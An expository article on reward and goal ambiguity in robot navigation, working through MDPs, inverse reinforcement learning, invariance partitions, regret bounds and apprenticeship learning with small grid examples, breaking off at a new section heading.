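# Reward ambiguity and goal ambiguity in robot navigation: how much uncertainty about the objective a planner can tolerate

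## What it means for a robot's objective to be ambiguous

A mobile robot's objective usually combines a place to reach with things to minimize on the way, such as time, battery use, damage to a lawn, and discomfort to people nearby. The objective is ambiguous when all the information the robot has, including its instructions and any examples people have shown it, fits more than one version of the objective. Uncertainty about the place is called goal ambiguity, while uncertainty about what to minimize is called reward ambiguity because planners often treat these quantities as negative rewards. A delivery robot sent to "the entrance" of a building with two entrances faces goal ambiguity. If it knows which entrance to use but not whether it may cut across the grass, it faces reward ambiguity.

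Robots often have to set off before anyone has settled exactly what their objective is. Sometimes this does no harm because the same route is best under every possible objective, but sometimes the robot ends up at the wrong building. Research on telling these cases apart draws on path planning, machine learning and the study of how observers infer an agent's aims from its movements.

### A robot on a small grid

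Much of this work describes the robot's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that may involve chance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) writes an MDP as a list of six items, (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). A small campus map can show what each one does.

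The map is a grid two rows high and five columns wide. The robot starts at the left end of the bottom row and has to reach an entrance at the right end. The three cells in between are lawn. A paved path runs along the top row, and people sit on a bench next to its middle cell.

The ten cells are the states, S. The actions, A, are up, down, left and right. The transition function τ gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. On dry ground, "right" moves the robot one cell to the right with probability 1, while on mud it might succeed nine times in ten. The robot always starts in the bottom-left cell, so the starting distribution μ₀ gives that cell probability 1. The reward function R assigns a number to each step, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends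 only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A policy π is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state. Its value at a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state on, V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]. The planner searches for an optimal policy, which is one with the highest value.

Someone still has to supply R, usually by picking features, which are measurable aspects of a step or a route, and giving each one a weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write the reward of a state as R(s) = θᵀφ(s), where φ lists the features and θ the weights, and then add up the features over a whole route. Three features matter on the campus map.

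| Route | Moves | Lawn cells | Cells beside people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Along the path | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The robot receives a penalty of 1 per move, plus g per lawn cell and p per cell beside people, with no discount. The total penalty is 4 + 3g for crossing the lawn and 6 + p for taking the path. Every other route has a penalty at least as large as one of these two, so the lawn is better exactly when 3g is less than 2 + p. Navigation research uses similar weighted sums with more terms. In the simulated crowds of *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), the true reward has a weight of 0.10 on clearance from pedestrians, −0.20 on how far pedestrians swerve because of the robot, 0.30 on progress towards the goal, 0.05 on smoothness and −0.25 on collisions.

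Regret measures how much worse a robot does because of a mistake about the weights. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gap between the expected value of the best policy and that of the policy being judged, both under the same reward. Suppose p is 0 and the true g is 1, so that the path costs 6 and the lawn 7. A robot that assumes g = 0.5 calculates a cost of 5.5 for the lawn, crosses it, and incurs a regret of 1. If the true g is 3, the same crossing has a regret of 7. If the true g is 0.1, the robot's estimate of g is five times too high, but its regret is zero because the lawn is still the best route.

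### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse of planning: it starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a groundskeeper steers the robot by remote control and takes the path. If the groundskeeper always chooses the route with the highest total reward, the robot can conclude only that 3g is at least 2 + p. If p is 0, for example, g could be 1 or 50.

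*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why observed behaviour doesn't determine the reward. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the observed one. Second, multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Third, two substantively different rewards may both make the observed route the best, as the lawn penalties of 1 and 50 do. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), calls this problem "reward ambiguity".

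People also make mistakes, so many methods assume a Boltzmann-rational driver, who picks better options with exponentially higher probability but sometimes errs. In the standard version, which Merker and colleagues start from, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β sets how reliable the driver is. For the two routes with costs of 6 and 7, the driver picks the lower-cost one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3. Skalse and colleagues apply the same formula to single actions and score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available in that state.

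### Two definitions

Skalse and colleagues define reward ambiguity by treating a source of information as a function f that turns a reward function into data, such as a driver's route or a ranking of several routes. If R* is the true reward, the robot sees f(R*), and every R with f(R) = f(R*) remains possible. The reward is ambiguous when more than one R remains. On the campus map, after a perfect driver has taken the path, every pair (g, p) for which 3g is at least 2 + p remains possible. A thousand more drives between the same two cells would not rule out any of these pairs, and in other problems too, several reward functions often fit even unlimited data. A planner can tolerate the ambiguity whenever all the remaining rewards lead to the result it needs.

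Goal ambiguity is uncertainty about which states complete the task. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues, 2018) describes a rescue robot that has a map of a building and a list of places where victims may be. These places are the potential goals. The true goals are some non-empty subset of them, but the robot does not know which. With three places on the list, there are seven possible subsets, and the robot assigns a probability to each. Its goal is ambiguous as long as more than one subset has a probability above zero.

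A goal is a special kind of reward function. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the goal state absorbing, so that a robot that enters it stays there at no cost, and give every action elsewhere a positive cost. In a programming exercise by Gammelli and colleagues, a drone flying across a grid incurs a cost of 1 for each step away from the target cell. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 when the state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the campus robot receives that reward once, on arrival, with γ = 0.9. Arriving on the fourth move is then worth 0.73 and arriving on the sixth 0.59, so this reward favours the shorter route even without a cost per step. Two candidate goals are two candidate reward functions, so goal ambiguity is formally a case of reward ambiguity.

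The distinction is still useful because a wrong goal sends the robot to the wrong place, while a wrong cost sends it to the right place by a bad route. In the undiscounted model, a robot that parks at the wrong entrance incurs a cost at every further step, so its regret grows without limit, whereas the robot that took g to be 0.5 instead of 1 had a total regret of one unit. A wrong cost can still do more harm, since knocking over a patient on the way to the right hospital ward is worse than waiting outside the wrong one.

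Some navigation systems make the same split between core requirements and adjustable preferences. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), reaching the goal without collisions is a core requirement. Efficiency, speed and distance from people and objects depend on a vector of weights, which can change during the run as the user's preferences change.

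### Other things a robot may be unsure of

A robot with a clear objective can still be unsure what to do. In *Synchronize or Reveal*, Katter, Suilen and colleagues (2026) study a warehouse robot with a known target zone and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. One scan may match several aisles and even opposite headings, so the command "forward" can lead towards an opening or a wall, depending on which guess about the robot's position is right.

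Moving can resolve a robot's uncertainty about its location in two ways. The robot can make moves that would produce different scans from different starting points, or moves that lead from every possible starting point to the same final spot. The second method has no counterpart for objectives, because driving can't merge two guesses about which entrance the customer meant.

Uncertainty about the effects of actions belongs in the transition function. In the exercise by Gammelli and colleagues, a drone flies through a storm that sometimes replaces its chosen move with a random one. The probability of this falls with distance from the storm's eye, and is about 30% at the starting corner and 77% at the target. The drone's path is uncertain, but its target is a single known cell, so a standard MDP covers this case. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) lists the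 assumptions of a standard MDP: a known starting state, a state the robot can observe fully and accurately, actions whose effects may vary, and a task given as a reward, which is the only assumption that concerns the objective.

Goal ambiguity often occurs together with uncertainty about the map. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a robot starts in an unknown building and is given only a category, such as "cabinet". It has to explore because it does not know where the cabinets are or how many there are. Even with a complete map, it would not know which particular cabinet the user has in mind.

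As a rough test, if a robot had an exact map, its exact position and perfectly reliable wheels, any remaining doubt about what to do would concern the objective. The rescue robot is a borderline case, since it has a clear condition to satisfy and a map that showed the victims would tell it which places satisfy that condition. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for spoken or written orders. Another camera view can resolve doubt about what is in the workspace, but the robot has to ask the user about a preference they never stated. In both situations the planner has a list of candidate places and does not know which are right, so both are cases of goal ambiguity.

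### "Near the door" and "the door"

In a room with two doors, an instruction to go to "the door" is ambiguous because the robot fails if it goes to the wrong one. An instruction to wait "near the door" is broad but not ambiguous, even though it allows dozens of spots. Any of them will satisfy the user, so the robot can take the one that is easiest to reach and lose nothing.

Saisubramanian and colleagues use subsets of possible goals to distinguish a broad goal from an ambiguous one. A broad goal is a single subset with more than one member and a probability of 1. An order to go to "the door" is ambiguous when there are two doors, so the probability is divided between {left door} and {right door}. If the user then adds that either door will do, {left door, right door} has a probability of 1. The goal is now broad, although the possible places are the same.

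A probability distribution over places can represent either the user's indifference among them or the robot's ignorance of which one is the goal, and a planner that has only the distribution cannot tell which. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) argues that robots should plan towards such distributions instead of points or fixed sets. It uses a uniform distribution for a region where any point is acceptable, such as a room the robot has to be in, and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution where the robot estimates its target from noisy observations. The spread reflects the user's indifference in the first case and the robot's ignorance in the second.

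Everyday instructions are often both broad and ambiguous, such as "near the door" in a room with two doors. "Near" also has no exact limit, since one metre surely counts and four may not. The robot can avoid that problem by stopping very close to a door, but it still has to choose which one, unless the doors are so close together that one spot is near both.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

A robot's objective can be ambiguous because the designer left something out. For example, a cost function that counts only distance effectively gives crossing a lawn a weight of zero. That could mean that the owner doesn't mind the robot crossing the lawn, or that the designer forgot to include a penalty for it.

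Demonstrations can be ambiguous in the same way. Merker and colleagues describe a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter, in which case its true weight is near zero. Or it may matter but the person was not attending to it, which Merker and colleagues model by giving each feature its own β and setting the one for distance near zero. Both explanations predict the same demonstrations. More demonstrations help only if they include situations where the possible explanations predict different behavior. On the campus map, an informative drive would be one between two points where crossing three lawn cells saves ten moves instead of two. If the groundskeeper still keeps to the path, 3g must be at least 10 + p.

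Language can also make an objective ambiguous. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) includes household orders that fit several objects in a scene, such as "move the chair near the table" when several chairs are near the table. It also includes orders that depend on a subjective or relative attribute, so even a full inventory of the room would not identify the object. A demonstration can sometimes clarify what a vague command refers to, which is one reason *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with language.

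Robots that learn by trial and error can end up with an ambiguous goal even when no one has given them a vague instruction. In an example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze, but the training mazes seldom put the cheese anywhere except the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore take the same moves in nearly every training maze, so a policy that always heads for the corner, a proxy goal, earns almost as much reward as one that seeks the cheese.

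## How to measure the uncertainty a plan can tolerate

On the campus map, seeing a perfect driver take the path left many lawn penalties possible, and the path was a best route under all of them. A map with only one unknown number makes it easier to measure how much of this uncertainty a plan can tolerate.

A robot can reach its goal by two routes. The long route crosses 10 cells of dirt, and the short route crosses 4 cells of dirt and 2 of grass. Each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1 and each grass cell a penalty of g, which the robot does not know. The total penalty is 10 for the long route and 4 + 2g for the short one, so the short route is better when g is below 3, and the routes tie when g is 3.

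If g lies anywhere between 3.1 and 1,000, the long route is best, so a robot with only that information can take it and lose nothing. Narrowing g to between 2.99 and 3.01 still doesn't settle which route is best, but the robot has little to lose by choosing wrong. If it takes the short route and g is 3.01, the trip totals 10.02 instead of 10. In general, picking the wrong route loses 2 × |g − 3|, because the routes differ by two grass cells.

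| Possible values of g | Most the robot can lose on the short route | Most it can lose on the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.9 | 0 | 6 |
| 2.9 to 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 3.1 to 1,000 | 1,994 | 0 |

### Sorting reward functions into groups

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of evidence as a function f of the reward function. They also treat a use of the reward function as a function, which turns the reward function into the result someone wants. We call this second function h here, since g is already the cost of grass. When the use is planning a robot's route, h(R) is the set of best routes under R.

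Each of these functions sorts all possible reward functions into groups. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group under f when f(R₁) = f(R₂), which means that the evidence would look the same whichever of them was true. Skalse and colleagues call the full set of groups the invariance partition of f. On the two-route map, g alone determines the reward function, so a partition simply cuts up the number line. The best-route function h has three groups: g below 3, g equal to 3, and g above 3. (Research on which questions a robot should ask calls such groups decision regions.)

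The use h tolerates the ambiguity of the evidence f if, for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂, f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies h(R₁) = h(R₂). If we group reward functions by their value under f, and separately by their value under h, each f group fits inside a single h group. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ⪯ h, meaning "f is no more ambiguous than h".

Suppose the owner of the grass tells the robot only whether a grass cell costs less than, the same as, or more than a dirt cell. This source divides the values of g into three groups, which are below 1, equal to 1, and above 1. The values 2 and 5 fall in the same group but have different best routes, so the condition fails. The answer "less" would still let the robot safely take the short route, but the condition requires every possible answer to be good enough.

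The symbol ⪯ also compares two sources of evidence. An owner who reports g exactly gives strictly more information than one who rounds it to the nearest whole number, because rounding turns both 2.6 and 3.4 into 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source, so a robot that has only the rounded number cannot distinguish 2.6 from 3.4 by any later calculation.

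Some sources of information can't be ranked by how much ambiguity they leave. For example, the answer to "Is g above 2.7?" separates 2.6 from 3.4 but not 0 from 2, and the rounded number does the reverse. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone. The combination may still leave too much. A robot with both the answer and the rounded number can't tell 2.8 from 3.4, which have different best routes.

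They also place many common sources of evidence in this order. Most of these sources provide enough information to find a best policy if the robot plans in the same environment that the evidence came from. An exception is a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes. Suppose a person prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and arriving on time to getting stuck. A safe road always gets the robot there on time, while a muddy road gives it an even chance of arriving early or getting stuck. The same ranking fits values of 10, 9 and 0, which make the safe road better (9 against an average of 5), and values of 10, 1 and 0, which make the muddy road better (an average of 5 against 1).

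Comparisons by a Boltzmann-rational person are more informative than error-free ones, because the error rate shows how far apart the options are. This inference requires many repeated comparisons and a person whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. In general, the partitions describe what unlimited data could reveal under a correct model of the person, so a robot with only ten comparisons has more uncertainty about the objective than its partition suggests.

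### The same evidence for different uses

A robot may need to rank its routes as well as find the best one. Suppose the two-route map also has a middle route with 8 dirt cells and 1 grass cell, which costs 8 + g. The short route beats it whenever g is below 4, and the long route beats it whenever g is above 2, so it is never the best and the groups for the best route don't change. But if a fallen tree blocks the short route, the robot should take the middle route when g is below 2 and the long route when g is above 2. To rank all three routes, it has to know where g lies relative to 2, 3 and 4.

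*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes reward functions that share the same best policies from those that rank all policies alike. Reward functions that rank all policies alike always have the same best policies, but two with the same best policies may rank the rest differently. The full ranking matters even when nothing blocks the robot's way, because the learning algorithms used in practice often fail to find the best policy, as Skalse and colleagues point out. A robot that has to settle for another policy needs a reward function that ranks the others correctly.

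Other uses tolerate no ambiguity. If the owner wants to predict the cost of a trip by the short route, the answer is 4 + 2g, so any error in g makes the answer wrong.

### From no loss to a small loss

The partition test does not distinguish a loss of 0.02 from a loss of 1,994. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that a single extra reward function with a different best plan makes the test fail, however small the difference. They replace it with a test that has a threshold.

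Let L(r, x) be the loss from carrying out plan x if r is the true reward function. For route planning, this loss is the regret. The robot can tolerate its uncertainty to within Δ if at least one plan x has L(r, x) ≤ Δ for every reward function r that fits the evidence. If Δ = 0, one plan must be best under all of these reward functions. When g lies between 2.9 and 3.1, either route meets the condition for Δ = 0.2. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest Δ that any plan can achieve the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that use.

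Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two reward functions that remain possible. With Δ set to 0.1, the actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ are worth 1, 0 and 0 under r₁, and 0.9, 1 and 0 under r₂. The best action differs between the two reward functions, so the partition test fails, but a robot that picks a₁ loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli add that choosing between a₁ and a₂ with equal probability would be even better. That seems to be a slip, since the robot would then lose 0.5 on average if r₁ were true. The best mixture picks a₂ about one time in eleven and has an average loss of about 0.09 under both reward functions.

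The same measure works when the desired result is a number. In a small simulation by Lazzati and Metelli, Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more she would value a driver who always steers right than one who always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback from Alice, the reward functions that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An algorithm that used an arbitrary one of these reward functions could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the feedback is not enough to determine which driver Alice prefers.

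Neither test uses probabilities. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that g is 2 and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is 5. The partition test fails and the short route has a worst-case loss of 4, just as if the two values were equally likely. But the expected loss on the short route is only 0.004. Lazzati and Metelli leave out probabilities deliberately because they assume the robot knows which reward functions are possible and nothing about how likely each one is. If the robot has trustworthy probabilities, both tests ignore that information.

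### Small errors on every step

A robot often has an estimate of the reward for every step and some idea of how far off each estimate could be. These are enough to put an upper limit on the loss, even if nobody can list the routes or find the thresholds between them.

Let R be the true reward function and R̂ the estimate, and suppose they differ by at most ε on any step. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under R over H steps, and Ĵ(π) for the same total under R̂. Since each step contributes an error of at most ε, J(π) and Ĵ(π) differ by at most εH for any policy. Let π* be the best policy under R and π̂ the best under R̂, which is the one the robot carries out. Then

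J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + εH ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + εH ≤ J(π̂) + 2εH.

The first and last steps each replace one total with the other, which introduces an error of at most εH. The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the estimate, so π* can't do better there. The robot therefore loses at most 2εH compared with following π*. If it plans ten steps ahead with an error of at most 0.1 per step, it loses at most 2.

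With discounting, the errors add up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For an error of 0.1, this limit is again 2 when γ = 0.9, but it is 20 when γ = 0.99. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) includes a lemma of this kind, showing that a policy optimal for one set of rewards is still near-optimal after a small change to them. The middle step of the argument also appears in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023), in a proof that bounds the loss from random changes to the reward.

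A robot can lose the full 2εH. Suppose two separate routes have ten cells each, and the robot estimates that every cell costs 1. The true cost is 1.1 per cell on one route and 0.9 on the other. Because the estimated totals are equal, the robot may take the route that costs 11 instead of the one that costs 9, and lose 2.

The loss is usually much smaller than the formula allows. On the two-route map, suppose the robot knows the cost of dirt and has an error of at most 1 in the cost of grass. The formula allows a loss of 2 × 1 × 10 = 20. But the robot knows the exact cost of the long route and can be wrong about the short one by at most 2, so it can't lose more than 2. The formula allows for an error at every step, with all the errors favouring the wrong route. Errors that affect both routes equally cancel out, so a robot that overestimates the cost of every cell on two ten-cell routes by the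 same amount still picks the better one.

The size of ε can be misleading in other ways too. It can be large when two reward functions differ only in scale, which never affects the best route. Skalse and Abate point out that it can also be small when two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders, because a reward function and its negative are numerically close if all rewards are tiny.

STARC distances, short for "standardised reward comparison", measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove differences that cannot affect how the functions rank policies, rescale both functions to the same size, and then measure the remaining difference. In the standard version, the distance is between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate prove that the greatest possible loss is at most a constant times this distance times the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. They also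 prove a lower limit of the same form, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The size of each group in an invariance partition can then be defined as the largest distance between any two of its members.

Because of the rescaling, the distance does not measure how serious the loss would be. A loss of a tenth of the gap between the best and worst policies could mean a ten-second delay in an empty corridor or an injury in a hospital ward. The limit 2εH keeps the original units, but it reflects harm only as accurately as the reward function does. If the reward function weights a collision the same as 5 seconds of delay, a robot can have a tiny error by that measure and still do a lot of damage.

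### Matching an expert's totals

A robot can sometimes do well without any estimate of the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. For a policy π, they add up each feature over a trip, discounting later steps, and average the totals over many trips. The list of these averages, μ(π), is called the policy's feature expectations. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of these averages, w·μ(π).

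Suppose the robot finds a policy π whose totals are within ε of the expert's totals, μ_E, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists. Then for any weights w of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results never gives more than the product of their lengths. The robot does nearly as well as the expert under every such weighting, so it doesn't matter which one is true. If the robot's totals match the expert's exactly, the two earn the same reward, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes.

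Suppose an expert on the two-route map takes the short route and crosses 4 dirt cells and 2 grass cells. The robot's wheels sometimes slip, so it averages 4.3 dirt cells and 2.4 grass cells. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance between the expert's counts and the robot's is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the weights are 0.6 on dirt and 0.8 on grass, which have a length of 1, the robot's average cost is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 higher than the expert's, which equals the guarantee's limit. If the actual costs are 1 and 3, the weights have a length of about 3.16, so the limit is 3.16 × 0.5 = 1.58, and the actual loss is 1.5.

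To find a matching policy, the robot starts with an arbitrary one. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. If the margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. At the end it can mix the policies by picking one at random before each trip. An expert who takes each of the two routes half the time averages 7 dirt cells and 1 grass cell, and the robot can match this by tossing a coin to choose its route. With k features it never has to mix more than k + 1 policies.

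Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each square block of cells. The robot needed only a few example trips to come close to the expert's performance. Their theorem gives a far higher number of trips as enough. For this grid, with γ = 0.99, it takes about ten million trips to guarantee with 95% confidence that the robot's total reward is within 1 unit of the expert's, where the highest possible total is 100.

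Another experiment used two-minute demonstrations of five driving styles in a simulated car. In one style, "nasty", the demonstrator tried to hit as many other cars as possible. The demonstrator was in collision for 11.7% of the discounted time, and the learned policy for 13.3%. The match was looser for lane position, with the demonstrator in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learned policy 32%. Even a perfect match guarantees only that the robot does as well as the expert, so it doesn't make the robot safe if the expert drives badly.

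*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* connects this method with the bounded-loss test. According to Lazzati and Metelli, imitation algorithms like this one look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the expert over a set of possible reward functions. Gammelli and colleagues present the method in their textbook as a way to handle reward ambiguity, and they require the robot to match the expert from every starting state.

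Matching the totals guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the totals differ. For example, when g is 3, the long and short routes have the same cost, even though their totals of (10, 0) and (4, 2) are 6.3 apart.

The guarantee also depends on the units of the features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that it holds only if the scale the method uses for each feature matches the true one. If the robot with the slipping wheels counts grass in units of ten cells, its distance from the expert shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, although it drives the same way. But the penalty for grass is now 30 per unit, so the limit on the robot's loss rises from 1.58 to about 9.1. An algorithm that stops once the distance is small enough could stop too early.

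A missing feature can do more damage. If the feature list leaves out people on benches, a robot can match the expert's dirt and grass totals exactly while driving past every bench. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest reward per step that the features fail to capture. The reasoning is the same as for errors on every step. If the uncaptured part is at most e per step, it changes the robot's total by at most e/(1 − γ) and the expert's by the same amount, so the gap between them grows by at most 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the gap grows by at most 2.

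### When the map changes

All these measures are specific to one environment. If a new gate shortens the long route from 10 dirt cells to 6, the short route is best only when g is below 1. A robot that knew g was between 0.5 and 2.5 could safely take the short route before, but now its path cost could be 3 higher than the best route's. Matching the expert's old dirt and grass totals doesn't help either. If g is 2, the expert would now go through the gate, with a path cost of 6, while a robot that still aims for 4 dirt cells and 2 grass cells would have a path cost of 8.

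A learned reward can fail when the effects of actions change, even if the layout stays the same. Suppose a robot on a slope slides to the left or right cell with equal probability, and its reward depends on where it lands. Rewards of 5 and 5 have the same average as rewards of 105 and −95, so a driver who cares about the average behaves the same way in both cases. If rain shifts the odds to 51% left and 49% right, the averages become 5 and 7. More extreme pairs of rewards can make this gap arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of how people act, any change in the transition probabilities can leave the learned reward at a STARC distance of 1 from the true one, which is the maximum.

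That result holds only if rewards depend on where the robot lands and can be arbitrarily large. If every reward lay between −10 and 10, the same rain could change an average of 5 by at most 0.1. If the reward depended only on the robot's current cell and its action, the evidence would determine the average itself, and the odds of sliding left or right would not affect it.

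## Choosing a route when several cost functions remain possible

Suppose the robot on the two-route map knows only that g lies between 0 and 4. The long route has a cost of 10 whatever g is, while the short route has a cost of 4 + 2g, which is between 4 and 12. Neither route is best for every possible g, and several reasonable rules for choosing between them lead to different choices.

### Four rules for the same choice

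If the robot has probabilities for the values of g, it can pick the route with the lowest expected cost. The short route's expected cost is 4 plus twice the mean of g, so the robot takes it when the mean is below 3. If all values from 0 to 4 are equally likely, the mean is 2 and the short route costs 8 on average.

A robot that has no probabilities for the possible cost functions can compare the worst case of each route. The short route could cost 12 and the long route never costs more than 10, so the robot takes the long one. In work on rewards, this rule is called maximin because it maximizes the minimum reward.

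Under the minimax regret rule, a route's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best route for the same value of g. The short route's regret is largest when g is 4, where its cost is 2 higher than the long route's. The long route's regret is largest when g is 0, where its cost is 6 higher than the short route's. The robot picks the short route because its largest regret is smaller.

The planner can reduce its worst-case average regret further by choosing its route at random. If it takes the short route with probability q, its average regret is 2q when g is 4 and 6(1 − q) when g is 0. The larger of these is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.75, where both are 1.5.

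| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, if the mean of g is 2 | 8 | 10 | Short |
| Worst-case cost | 12 | 10 | Long |
| Largest regret | 2 | 6 | Short |
| Largest average regret, with a random choice | 2 if always taken | 6 if always taken | Short with probability 0.75, for a regret of 1.5 |

The 1.5 is an average over many random choices. On a single trip with g at 0, the robot has a one-in-four chance of losing 6. Randomizing therefore makes more sense for a robot that repeats the trip every day than for one that makes it once.

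Worst-case cost and minimax regret also set different thresholds for avoiding the short route. Under the worst-case rule, the robot avoids it if g might be above 3, even if grass probably costs nothing. Under minimax regret without randomizing, the robot avoids it only if g might be above 6, because the long route costs 6 more than the short one if grass costs nothing.

A robot can also compromise between rules. Xu and Mannor warn that worst-case planning can be too conservative, and they compute the whole range of trade-offs between performance under a best-guess model and performance in the worst case. If a robot takes the short route with probability q and its best guess for g is 2, its average cost is 10 − 2q when the guess is right and 10 + 2q when g is 4. Lowering the average cost by one unit under the best guess therefore raises it by one unit in the worst case.

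### Why the expected cost ignores the spread

Compare a robot that is sure g is 2 with one that thinks g is either 0 or 4, with equal probability. For both of them the short route has an expected cost of 8, so both take it. The reason is that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, and the average of a weighted sum is the same sum with average weights:

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that if a robot computes a full probability distribution over reward functions and then plans for the expected reward, it might as well have kept only the mean.

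That is no longer true if a person who knows g can see which route the robot is about to take and redirect it. If g is certainly 2, the person lets the robot take the short route, at a cost of 8. If g is 0 or 4, the robot ends up on the better route in either case, at a cost of 4 or 10, which averages 7. The chance to be corrected lowers the uncertain robot's expected cost by 1 but doesn't change the certain robot's cost.

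Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves a general version of this for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's approval. Waiting never hurts if the person always decides correctly, and it helps whenever the robot thinks either answer might be right. Waiting can do harm if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell's example is a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to its only passenger, a toddler.

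### Regret as a game against an adversary

On a map with two routes, the regrets are easy to list by hand. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, set up the same calculation for any MDP. They describe a policy by a list f, which gives the expected discounted number of times the robot takes each action in each state. A reward function is a list r with one reward for each state and action, so the policy's value is r·f. Linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on each entry of r, express what the robot has learned about the reward.

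The planner picks f. An imaginary adversary then picks a possible reward function r and a rival policy f′ that makes f look as bad as it can. The planner wants the f that leaves the adversary the least to gain:

min over f of max over r and f′ of (r·f′ − r·f).

If the smallest achievable worst-case loss is δ, then no policy beats the planner's by more than δ under any reward function that is still possible. This is the bounded-loss test from the previous section, except that the planner now looks for the policy that passes at the lowest threshold.

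Regan and Boutilier solve the problem by having the planner and the adversary take turns. On the two-route map, suppose the planner starts with the short route. The adversary chooses g = 4 and the long route, for a regret of 2. If the planner minimizes regret against only this choice, it switches to the long route, and the adversary chooses g = 0 and the short route, for a regret of 6. The planner then minimizes its maximum regret against both choices by taking the short route with probability 0.75. The adversary cannot raise the regret above 1.5, so the procedure stops.

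The adversary must choose one reward function for the whole trip. If it could choose again at every step, it might set the grass penalty to 4 in one cell and 0 in the next, although the true penalty is the same in both. Requiring a single choice rules out the usual step-by-step method for solving an MDP and makes the adversary's choice slow to compute. Finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

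Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to the worst case because regret penalizes a policy only when a better one was available. Suppose heavy mud might add 20 to the cost of every route. The mud would dominate a comparison of worst cases even though the robot can't avoid it, but it would add nothing to any route's regret. Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask the user.

### Comparing only the policies that could be best

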